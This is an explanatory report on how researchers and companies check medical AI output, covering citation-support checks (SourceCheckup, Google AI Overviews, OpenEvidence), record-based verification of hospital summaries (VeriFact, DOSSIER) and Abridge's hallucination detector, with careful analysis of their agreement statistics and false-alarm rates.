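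BODHI is a framework that encourages models to express doubt and seek context. It raised the rate of appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97% in one model and from zero to about 74% in another, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). Its developers have tested it only on written cases, and these rates don't measure how often a model asks questions when it already has enough information.

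Without such help, models in mid-2026 still often failed to ask for missing information. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had other language models judge the replies. Judges from companies other than the model's own found overconfident answers in 8% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The cuts were crude, and 14 of the 33 shortened messages checked were still answerable.

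The judges were also more lenient than one of the two independent clinicians who reviewed 50 of the replies. The four judges accepted between 66% and 84% of these replies, while one clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%. Afrasyab suggests the clinicians may have applied different but equally defensible standards. One doctor may want the system to ask before giving any advice, while another may accept advice that states its assumptions and says when to seek urgent help.

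## Checking whether cited sources support a medical answer

A model can cite web pages or papers so that readers can check its medical answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim or doesn't suit the reader's situation. Clicking the link usually exposes an invented source, but someone has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim.

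SourceCheckup, a program from researchers at Stanford University, uses a judge model to check whether cited sources support the statements in a medical answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used it to test seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 statement-source pairs. Their preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covers five models, 1,200 questions and about 24,000 statements, and describes each step in detail.

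### How SourceCheckup works

GPT-4 wrote one question based on each of 1,200 web pages. A third of the pages came from the Mayo Clinic's guides for patients, a third from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a third from a Reddit forum where members of the public ask doctors for advice. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and cite its sources.

GPT-4 then split every answer into statements that make sense on their own. For example, one answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic make-up develop iron-overload disease, and GPT-4 split this into two statements. Next, the program downloaded the cited pages and asked GPT-4 whether each page confirmed each statement, one pair at a time. An answer with six statements and two pages needs 12 comparisons. A system called VeriFact uses a similar design to check hospital summaries against the patient's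 own record.

A statement counts as supported if at least one of the pages cited in the answer confirms it. This is lenient, because the model may have cited that page for a different sentence. But GPT-4 checks each statement against only one page at a time, so a statement that combines facts from two pages can fail even if the pages contain both facts.

Three doctors judged 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88%, while two doctors agreed with each other on 85% on average. A majority verdict is easier to match than a single doctor's because it evens out individual mistakes, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than a doctor. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors on 81% to 88% of pairs, so it was about as reliable as another doctor would have been.

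Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs of statements and sources from a model with web search, all of which GPT-4 had classed as unsupported, and confirmed 105 of them. As with other checks, a smaller share of flags would be correct if errors were rarer. If 5% of statements were unsupported, and GPT-4 correctly classed 88% of the supported statements and 88% of the unsupported ones, about 28% of its flags would be correct.

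### Results with and without web search

Wu and colleagues reported these results in the preprint:

| Model | Cited links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The models without search wrote web addresses from memory, and many of the links didn't work. GPT-4 with web search gave almost no broken links, but 31% of its statements were still unsupported. Missing citations probably explain much of that, because it gave no source in over 20% of its answers. If those answers were of typical length, they contained about two thirds of the unsupported statements, and about 87% of the statements in its other answers were supported.

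All five models are now old. The journal version tested GPT-4o with web search, which did about equally well. About 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Newer models still cite badly from memory. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 by telling it to cite a paper's number in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for every clinical claim about rare diseases. The model cited 577 different papers, but 78.9% came from unrelated fields and only 15.3% were clinically relevant. A doctor who looked up one of these citations would find a real paper, which might be more misleading than a broken link.

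### Why answers fail more often than statements

An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is. If each of n statements has the same chance s of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is

P = sⁿ

If an answer contains ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being supported by its cited source, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About 40% of such answers would therefore contain at least one unsupported statement. For 90% of them to be fully supported, each statement would need an almost 99% chance of being supported.

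Whether one statement in an answer is supported is not independent of whether the others are. GPT-4 with search wrote about 6.2 statements per answer, and 69% of them were supported, so the formula predicts that 10% of its answers would be fully supported, but 54% were. One reason for the gap is that a fifth of the answers had no sources, which concentrated unsupported statements in those answers. Without them, the formula predicts about 42%, and the actual figure is about 68%.

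Question difficulty probably explains some of the remaining gap. With search, GPT-4 fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of those based on the Reddit forum. The forum questions, which are closest to what a worried patient might type, were more open-ended and often required several sources.

### When a relevant source doesn't support the claim

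Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) gives an example from the SourceCheckup tests. GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The page it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways. The dose might be right, but a doctor could not confirm it from that page.

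In another case, the model wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but the cited study concluded that the evidence did not support this. A search engine could reasonably rank both pages highly because it looks for pages on the same subject, so a grounding check has to compare details such as the type of machine or the direction of a finding.

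Many quotes support a claim only in part. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models could back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes from sources. Under a strict standard, the quotes supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the cited claims, depending on the model, but quotes that gave no support were rare. For GPT-5.4 mini, 62.4% of claims had full support, and the figure rose to 99.5% when partial support was included. A claim can go beyond its quote by, for example, presenting an association as a cause. A yes-or-no check must count partly supported claims as either supported or unsupported, and this choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

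How the checker splits an answer into claims can also affect the result. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer which said that doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare. An older splitting method dropped the condition, leaving "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The checker would then look for support for an unconditional claim that the answer didn't make.

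### Google's AI Overviews

The largest recent independent test covers a service for the general public, Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries with citations that Google's Gemini model writes at the top of search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

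The classifier HallOumi compared each statement with the pages cited for it and found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. Because HallOumi was stricter than human reviewers, the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that was not in any of the cited pages.

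The researchers excluded 2,618 statements because at least one cited page could not be opened and none of the readable pages supported the statement. Counting all of these as unsupported would lower the uncorrected figure to 39%, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 56%. Neither figure is directly comparable with SourceCheckup's results, because the researchers used a different judge, HallOumi, and checked each statement only against the pages it cited.

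A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence searches medical literature and answers clinicians' questions with citations. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, cites the company as reporting that over 40% of US physicians consult the service daily, but found only eleven studies of it up to January 2026.

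OpenEvidence's references appear to be real. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the system's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not test whether the references supported the answers.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. When they could see the citations, OpenEvidence's win rate on ease of verification was 60 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

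This is good evidence that doctors like the answers, but we can't infer much from it about whether the citations support them. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is too short to read many papers. In the main analysis, physicians rated source quality without seeing any citations. Their agreement on which answers were easier to verify was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.09 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). None of the researchers has ties to OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of those it contacted completed the evaluation.

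An earlier study found that general models did better than OpenEvidence, and this finding led to a heated dispute. The journalist Spichak, who reported on the dispute, notes a lack of independent evaluations of whether either kind of model improves patient outcomes.

Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested the citations more directly by asking OpenEvidence about drug treatments. They found inaccuracies in how it summarised its sources, according to a library association's notice, WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026). Such tests are uncommon for medical AI. The scoping review *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that 116 of 157 studies of systems that retrieve sources did not check whether the evidence supported the output.

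### What a supported statement can still get wrong

Wu and colleagues measured whether the cited sources support an answer rather than whether the answer is true, partly because medical experts can disagree about what is true. They acknowledge that a system could get a perfect score just by quoting its sources word for word. It would get that score even if the sources were wrong.

In the Google test, the share of supported statements in an overview had almost no correlation with its score for accuracy and completeness (0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and then look for citations that match. The correlation may also be low because a citation check examines only the statements that are present, and missing content accounted for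 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost.

A source can also be out of date or unsuitable for the case. If GPT-4 had cited an old page about monophasic defibrillators, its 360-joule dose could have passed the check but still been wrong for a doctor with a biphasic machine, which uses less energy and is now more common. The doctor's location matters too. *OpenEvidence*, a review from a Canadian perspective, notes that the service of that name often assumes its user practises in the United States. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standard searches on OpenEvidence, and the results from the United States agreed better with treatment guidelines.

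Selective citation is harder to detect. Suppose that three trials of a drug found a benefit and seven found none. If an answer described only the three positive trials and cited them correctly, SourceCheckup would rate every statement as supported, because it reads only the pages that the model cited. To find the other seven, a checker would have to search the literature itself. Even then, sources that agree may rest on the same evidence or share a bias, as *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* warns. Only nine of the 157 studies in the scoping review tested how systems handled conflicting evidence.

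## VeriFact: checking a hospital summary against the patient's record

SourceCheckup checks medical answers against the web pages they cite. A hospital summary usually has no citations, so software that checks one must first search the patient's notes for passages relevant to each statement.

VeriFact, a system from Stanford University, does this search automatically. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested it on the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. They released a preprint in January 2025, and the journal NEJM AI published the final version that December.

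### From summary to verdict

One patient in the study was a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, summarised his stay in six sentences. According to one, he needed vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and intubation (a breathing tube) because of worsening septic shock.

VeriFact first splits the summary into chunks of at most about 100 words. A language model then rewrites each chunk as atomic claims, simple sentences that each make one assertion. The six sentences became 30 claims. The sentence about septic shock became two claims, because the shock might explain the vasopressors but not the breathing tube.

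VeriFact splits every note in the patient's record except the discharge summary into facts in the same way. It stores the facts in a database, along with the type and time of each note. The typical patient in the study had 25 notes, averaging about 375 words each.

For each claim, VeriFact runs two searches of this database. One looks for facts similar in meaning to the claim, and the other for facts that share words with it. VeriFact merges the results and removes exact duplicates, which are common because hospital staff copy and paste text between notes. A reranking model then compares each fact with the claim and scores its relevance. The highest-scoring facts, up to 50, go to a judge model, which chooses one of three verdicts and gives a reason.

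| Verdict | Meaning | Claim about the 77-year-old man |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The record fully confirms the claim | He had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease |
| Not Supported | The record contradicts the claim or confirms only part of it | Worsening septic shock was the reason for his intubation |
| Not Addressed | The record does not mention it | He was vomiting when he arrived |

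The facts retrieved for the intubation claim included two nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason for the breathing tube. Another retrieved fact was that staff removed the tube shortly after the man returned to intensive care. The judge concluded that the summary gave the wrong reason for the intubation. A doctor could easily miss this error because the man did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but the shock was not the reason for the tube.

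VeriFact rated 27 of the 30 claims Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed. Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use such scores to accept a draft or send it back for revision before a clinician sees it. A blog post about the journal article, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), gives 95% support as a possible threshold. If the false reason for intubation had been the only error, 29 of the 30 claims (97%) would have been rated Supported and the draft would have passed. Showing the doctor the failed claims seems safer than relying on the percentage.

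### The test set

Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of the same stay, one by the hospital's doctors and one by Llama. The researchers split all the summaries into 9,108 atomic claims and, separately, into 4,182 sentences, for a total of 13,290 statements.

Three clinicians judged each statement against the record, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. If at least two agreed, their verdict became the consensus. All three chose different verdicts for 478 statements, so two more clinicians judged each of these, and a third joined them if they disagreed.

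The first round took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. No hospital could spare that much clinician time to check its routine summaries. All the clinicians were also authors of the study, though they had little chance to favour the model's summaries because they couldn't see the source of each statement.

The table shows how often VeriFact agreed with the consensus, depending on how many facts it gave the judge. The figures are from the best settings for each kind of statement.

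| Facts per statement | Model's summary, claims | Model's summary, sentences | Doctors' summary, claims | Doctors' summary, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 82.7% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| 25 | 85.3% | 91.2% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 92.7% | 64.9% | 66.8% |

The number of facts given to the judge mattered more than any other setting. A judge given only five facts will often reject a true claim because the fact that confirms it is not among them. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware could handle.

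VeriFact did better with sentences than with atomic claims, but the comparison was uneven. It checked sentences against sentences from the record and claims against claims, and a sentence holds about 2.2 times as much information as a claim. Fifty sentences therefore gave the judge about as much of the record as 110 claims would have.

### What changed in the published version

The published version reports agreement of up to 93.2%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. This is half a percentage point above the preprint's best result. The test set shrank slightly, to 13,070 statements. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the public dataset's page, that they removed statements that appeared twice in the same document, which may account for the difference.

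The larger change in the journal version was to add judges from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, in several sizes. In the preprint, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims, so an error it made in reading a note could have recurred when it checked the summary.

The blog post reports that the best judge was the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Reasoning added 4 to 5 percentage points of agreement, and increasing a model's size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added about 7. The judge did better with 100 facts than with 50, though smaller models got worse when given too many.

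The best approach was to split the summary into atomic claims but leave the record in whole sentences. For example, if a sentence in the record says that a patient started antibiotics for pneumonia and improved within two days, splitting it into three facts can lose the sequence of events.

### Why agreement flatters the checker

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, because it agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements while clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable because, as with SourceCheckup, a majority verdict is easier to match than another individual's.

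A fairer comparison would measure each clinician against the same consensus, and the published figures allow a rough estimate. When one of three clinicians dissents, two of the three pairs disagree but only one of the three individuals disagrees with the majority, so a clinician disagrees with the consensus about half as often as with a colleague. Clinicians disagreed with each other on 11.5% of atomic claims, so each would have matched the consensus on about 94%. This estimate slightly favors the clinicians, because their own votes helped form the consensus, but it is well above VeriFact's 88.8%.

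Agreement is also high because most of the statements are true. Suppose a summary contains 1,000 claims and the record supports 930 of them. A program that approves everything agrees with the clinicians on 93% of claims but finds no errors. A second program that catches 45 of the 70 unsupported claims but wrongly flags 80 sound ones agrees on only 89.5%, although only the second could help a doctor.

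The real share of supported claims was probably close to this. Two clinicians can disagree only if at least one of them chooses a negative verdict, so the average clinician must have chosen one for at least 5.75% of atomic claims. An upper limit comes from Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance:

AC1 = (a − e) / (1 − e), where e = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1)

Here, a is the observed agreement, q is the number of possible verdicts and πₖ is the share of ratings with verdict k. For the clinicians, a was 0.885 and AC1 was 0.88. Allowing for rounding, the average clinician therefore chose a negative verdict for at most about 9% of claims. The same calculations give 8% to 15% for sentences.

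| Comparison, for the model's summaries | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician with another | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| VeriFact with the consensus | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| One clinician with the consensus (estimate) | About 94% | About 92% |
| A program that always answers "Supported", with the average clinician (estimate) | 91–94% | 85–92% |

A program that approved every atomic claim would have agreed with a typical clinician more often than a second clinician did. VeriFact's result for sentences is stronger, because it scored about the same as an individual clinician and at least as high as a program that approved every sentence probably would.

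### How well VeriFact finds unsupported claims

The useful measures for a doctor are VeriFact's sensitivity to unsupported claims and the positive predictive value of its flags. AC1 also puts an upper limit on these. With the two negative verdicts merged into one, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 89.3% of atomic claims, and AC1 was 0.88. VeriFact and the clinicians therefore disagreed on 107 of every 1,000 claims, and the AC1 formula with two verdict categories (q = 2) shows that they both rejected at most about 27.

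If those 107 disagreements were half missed errors and half false alarms, VeriFact would have caught 27 of about 80 unsupported claims, and its sensitivity and positive predictive value would both be 34%. Either figure could be higher only if the other were lower. For sentences, the limit is higher, at about 59% for both. These limits apply to the preprint's system, and the stronger judge in the published version may do better.

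VeriFact was also poor at telling the two negative verdicts apart. It tended to choose Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed. In the configuration the preprint examines most closely, it never labelled a sentence from the model's summaries Not Addressed, so its sensitivity for that verdict was zero and its positive predictive value was undefined. In the bile duct patient's summary, for example, VeriFact marked his history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as Not Supported, even though its stated reason was that the retrieved notes did not mention it.

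A doctor probably needs to correct a statement that contradicts the record, but a statement that is missing from the record could be either an invention or new information that the doctor wants to add.

### Clinicians disagree about what the record supports

Clinicians also found the negative verdicts difficult. For atomic claims from the model's summaries, they agreed 88.7% of the time when at least one had chosen Supported, but only 34.0% when at least one had chosen Not Supported.

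Even 34% overstates the agreement. If one clinician rejects a claim and the other two approve it, one of the three pairs agrees, which counts as 33%. Across the whole test set, at least one clinician chose Not Supported for 3,402 statements. Agreement on these was between 31% and 34% in every group, and 478 of them were the three-way splits, so all three clinicians chose Not Supported for only about 4% to 8% of the 3,402, or roughly 140 to 270 statements.

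Some of this disagreement is about judgement, such as how much of a statement the notes must confirm before it counts as fully supported. Some may also arise because clinicians miss evidence in the notes. If one clinician finds a nursing note that contradicts the summary and the other two overlook it, the majority verdict will be Supported. If VeriFact finds the same note, the study will count its verdict as wrong. Some of VeriFact's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors in the summary that most of the clinicians missed. The estimates above can't separate these from VeriFact's own mistakes.

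Researchers could test VeriFact better by showing clinicians the notes behind each of its rejections and asking them to decide again. They could also plant errors in accurate summaries, so that they know the right verdicts in advance.

### Where the check goes wrong

The judge can only use what the search finds. Restricting the search to notes from the current admission lowered agreement on atomic claims from 88.8% to 83.6%, even though Llama wrote its summaries from those notes alone.

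The judge can also reach different verdicts from the same evidence when its order changes. One claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. VeriFact retrieved seven facts. Infection was the cause in most of those that gave one, but another fact was that he had taken Ambien instead of methadone the day before. The judge returned Not Supported and cited the infection when the facts were sorted by relevance, but returned Supported and cited the Ambien when they were sorted by time. The order made little difference on average, but it changed the verdict a doctor would see for this patient.

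Some errors arise when the summary is split into separate claims. One summary reported that several tests, including a heart ultrasound, had shown no sign of three conditions, one of which was an infection around the eye. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which is impossible. The judge then had to assess a claim that the summary never made.

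Checking whole sentences avoids this problem but creates others. Nearly 20% of the sentences from doctors' summaries could not be checked because they were fragments, instructions, questions or too vague, compared with only 0.4% of the atomic claims from the same text. A sentence can also mix true and false claims, and a single verdict doesn't show which part is wrong. If VeriFact had judged the bile duct patient's summary by whole sentences, and its verdicts had been consistent with those on the atomic claims, two of the six sentences would have failed and the summary's score would have been 67% instead of 90%.

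VeriFact treats the record as true. If a doctor corrects a mistaken diagnosis in a later note, the old note stays in the database and can still support the mistake. Copying and pasting makes this worse, since VeriFact removes exact duplicates but not slightly different versions of the same error. If a patient is new to the hospital, VeriFact has few notes to search and will label much of an accurate summary Not Addressed.

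The doctors' summaries test VeriFact on text whose authors had information missing from the record. MIMIC-III consists mainly of intensive care notes and reports on scans and heart tests, while the doctors had also seen notes from other wards and spoken to the patients. Agreement on atomic claims from their summaries was 64.9%. With the two negative verdicts merged, it was 79.2%, compared with 89.3% for the model's summaries.

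This is a problem for how hospitals would probably use the software. A doctor who corrects a draft from memory, or adds something the patient said that morning, improves the note but gives VeriFact more to flag. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact to perform worse when clinicians edit drafts. It would make sense to run the check before the doctor edits the draft, and perhaps to exempt the doctor's additions afterwards.

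VeriFact can't detect omissions either, so a summary that left out the man's septic shock altogether could get a perfect score.

### Turning a claim into a database query

VeriFact searches written notes, but much of a patient's record is in tables of test results, vital signs and medicines. DOSSIER (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024), built at MIT and Amazon, checks claims against those tables by turning each claim into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases.

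To check the claim that a patient had at least three diastolic blood pressure readings below 60 after first receiving a vasopressor, DOSSIER first links "diastolic blood pressure" and "vasopressor" to their codes in a standard medical vocabulary. A language model then writes a query from the claim, the codes and the tables' column headings. The query finds the time of the first vasopressor and returns every later diastolic reading below 60. The claim is true if the query returns three or more rows and false if it returns one or two. If it returns none, DOSSIER outputs "not enough information" and leaves the claim to the doctor.

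The table of medicines would list a drug by name rather than by class, such as "vasopressor". DOSSIER therefore also searches a knowledge graph, a database of 7.3 million medical relationships (for example, that warfarin is a blood thinner) drawn from the abstracts of published papers.

The language model receives none of the patient's data. This protects privacy and, by the researchers' estimate, cuts the cost to roughly a twenty-fifth of that of sending the whole record. It also limits what the model can invent. The model may write a bad query, but the query still returns real rows from the record, which a doctor can read. The researchers examined 100 claims that DOSSIER had correctly classified as true or false, and the rows justified the answer in every case.

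The test of DOSSIER used 4,250 claims about 100 hospital admissions, also from MIMIC-III. The table gives DOSSIER's accuracy with Claude 2, a 2023 model.

| Needs outside medical knowledge | Tables needed | Full system | Without the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| No | 2 | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| Yes | 1 | 68.9% | 52.0% |
| Yes | 2 | 75.1% | 53.4% |

These figures look worse than VeriFact's, but approving every claim would have scored only 40% on this test. The right answer was "true" for 40% of the claims, "false" for 10% and "not enough information" for half. The low scores in the last column are close to what a system would get by always answering "not enough information". Without the knowledge graph, DOSSIER almost never answered "true" or "false" when a claim needed outside knowledge.

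The knowledge graph and the medical codes did not always help. On claims that needed two tables but no outside knowledge, a version without either scored 82.6%, eight points higher than the full system.

Zhang and colleagues argue that writing queries works better than giving the records to a language model. Their baselines were small medical models that a hospital could run itself, which scored 27% to 53%, so part of DOSSIER's advantage came from using the more capable Claude 2. But with CodeLlama 13B, a small open model, DOSSIER still scored 51% to 75%, while ClinicalCamel 13B, a medical model of the same size, scored 27% to 38% when it read the records directly. The method itself therefore seems to help, at least with models of that generation.

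The researchers examined 50 of DOSSIER's errors. In 34% of them, the software failed to identify a medical term, as when it linked a "penicillin-containing product" to the code for penicillin allergy. Another 22% were logic errors in the query. For a claim about heart rates below 142, for example, the model wrote a query for rates of 142 or more. A doctor who looked at the returned rows could spot that mistake immediately.

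The claims came from 20 templates filled in at random, and some made little medical sense. When Claude 2 reworded 500 of them to sound more natural, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.8%. Claims in a real summary vary far more than the reworded ones, so accuracy seems likely to fall further.

DOSSIER is also weak at detecting invented treatments. If a summary says that a patient received warfarin but the tables contain no blood thinner, the query returns nothing and DOSSIER answers "not enough information", because staff may have given the drug without recording it. This caution means that an invented treatment gets the same answer as one that was given but not recorded.

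Neither system could replace the other. DOSSIER might establish when the man with cholangitis received vasopressors, but not why he had a breathing tube, because the reason was in the nursing notes. VeriFact found that reason, but it would have trouble checking the claim about three low blood pressure readings, because it would need every reading after the first vasopressor and its search returns only the facts that look most relevant.

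## Detecting and correcting unsupported claims in visit notes before the doctor reads them

VeriFact and DOSSIER only label claims. Some makers of ambient scribes have built software that also changes the draft note, so the doctor never sees many of the errors. This software can check most statements against the transcript of a single visit, which is usually much shorter than a hospital record.

*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, an August 2025 white paper from Abridge, describes one such system. Abridge, a US company, says more than 150 health systems use its scribe.

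### Five grades of support and three of severity

Abridge grades the claims in a draft note on two scales. The first is how well the conversation supports the claim. Suppose a patient mentions some chest pain, and her doctor tells her to stay on the same dose of metformin and have another HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar.

| Grade | Meaning | Example from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript states it | She takes metformin |
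| Reasonable inference | Most clinicians would confidently infer it | She has diabetes |
| Questionable inference | It is plausible, but so are other readings | Her diabetes is well controlled |
| Unmentioned | Nothing in the transcript suggests it | Her father had diabetes |
| Contradiction | The transcript says otherwise | She denies chest pain |

The second scale, severity, applies only to claims without direct support. An error is major if, left uncorrected, it would probably harm the patient's care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm. It is moderate if it could plausibly affect care but is unlikely to cause substantial harm, and minimal if it hardly matters. The scales are independent, so an invented remark about a patient's holiday is unmentioned but minimal, while a slightly wrong dose can be major.

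The two inference grades matter because a check that accepts only literal statements will reject a lot of sound medical writing. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tested this at the company Augnito on notes that a language model wrote from 100 consultations. They first told a judge model to reject anything the transcript did not state explicitly. It rejected 35.2% of claims on average, while human annotators rejected 10.4%. Even if the judge caught every error the humans did, about 70% of its flags would be false alarms. For example, it rejected "lisinopril" because the transcript used the brand name, Zestril.

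A second judge, told to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences, rejected 9.1%. That is close to the human figure, but the judge and the humans may have rejected different claims. The second judge also accepted a plan to consider a specialist referral if symptoms persisted, because guidelines recommend it, even though the doctor had never mentioned it. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a study of small language models for clinical documentation, uses a prompt that classes that kind of plan item as a fabrication. The stricter rule seems right for the plan, because a colleague who reads it will assume the doctor made that decision.

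Small changes in a reviewing model's instructions can have large effects. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions while keeping the model and the evidence the same. The share of suspected errors that the model confirmed ranged from 9.3% to 79.0%.

### From first draft to final draft

Abridge trained a language model on more than 50,000 examples to detect unsupported claims. Some came from public collections of hallucinations in general text, and others combined medical transcripts, EHR data and sample notes. For each claim in a draft, the model assigns a level of support and gives a written reason.

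A second system reads each rejected claim and the reason for its rejection. It then corrects the claim, deletes it, or keeps it if the detector was wrong to reject it.

In Abridge's example, a doctor asks a patient about medicines for depression. The patient says he has taken something for about two years, "Prozac I think?", then corrects himself to Lexapro. The first draft of the note contains Prozac. A check that only looked for the drug's name in the transcript would miss this error, but the detector detects the later correction and the second system changes the drug to Lexapro.

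Letting the second system overrule the detector should reduce the harm from false alarms, but it could also restore real errors. The white paper doesn't report how often the second system picks each option or how often its choice is right.

Both steps also rely on the transcript. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, an earlier Abridge white paper by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, reports that the company's speech recognition captured 97.0% of medical terms on one of its own benchmarks. If the software transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, checking the note against the transcript will support the wrong drug unless the EHR reveals the mistake.

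The doctor can catch such a mistake with a feature called Linked Evidence. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, when the doctor highlights any text in the note, the software highlights the matching passage in the transcript and can play the original audio. This makes it quick to check a doubtful sentence, but the doctor has to choose which sentences to check. The feature can't help with a sentence the software has deleted, because there is nothing to highlight. The doctor can search the transcript by keyword, but only after noticing that something is missing.

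### The 97% result

Abridge tested its detector on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters. The benchmark includes realistic claims and versions of them that Abridge altered to be unsupported to varying degrees. The detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims, and OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 82%.

Abridge built both the benchmark and the training data, so its detector may have trained on errors similar to those in the benchmark, while GPT-4o had not. The comparison is also weak evidence of how a current general model would do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Abridge now reports on its website that GPT-5.5 gives better results in Abridge's own product.

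Artificial errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) tested this at Amazon by removing facts from transcripts and leaving the notes unchanged, so that each note contained a known number of unsupported facts. They then measured how closely each detector's output correlated with that number. FENICE, the best existing detector on this test, had a correlation of 0.45, but only 0.10 on errors that language models had made on their own. For one of the researchers' own methods, in which a language model lists the facts in the transcript and the note and compares them, the correlation fell only from 0.43 to 0.36. Abridge's detector might also perform nearly as well on natural errors as on artificial ones, but only a test on its scribe's natural errors could show that.

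### Why the missing false alarm rate matters

The white paper doesn't give a false alarm rate. Without one, the 97% is hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged every claim would catch 100% of the unsupported ones.

Suppose that 1.47% of 1,000 note sentences are unsupported, the rate Asgari and colleagues found, and that the detector catches 97% of these. The false alarm rates in the table are assumptions.

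| Assumed false alarm rate | Unsupported sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.3 | 1.0 | 94% |
| 1% | 14.3 | 9.9 | 59% |
| 5% | 14.3 | 49.3 | 22% |

The notes in that study averaged about 29 sentences, so 1,000 sentences would fill about 35 notes. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a doctor who was shown every flag would see an average of more than one false alarm per note.

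A doctor might also reasonably prefer GPT-4o, even though it misses more errors, if its false alarm rate were much lower than Abridge's. For example, 55% of GPT-4o's flags would be correct if its rate were 1%, compared with only 22% of Abridge's if its rate were 5%.

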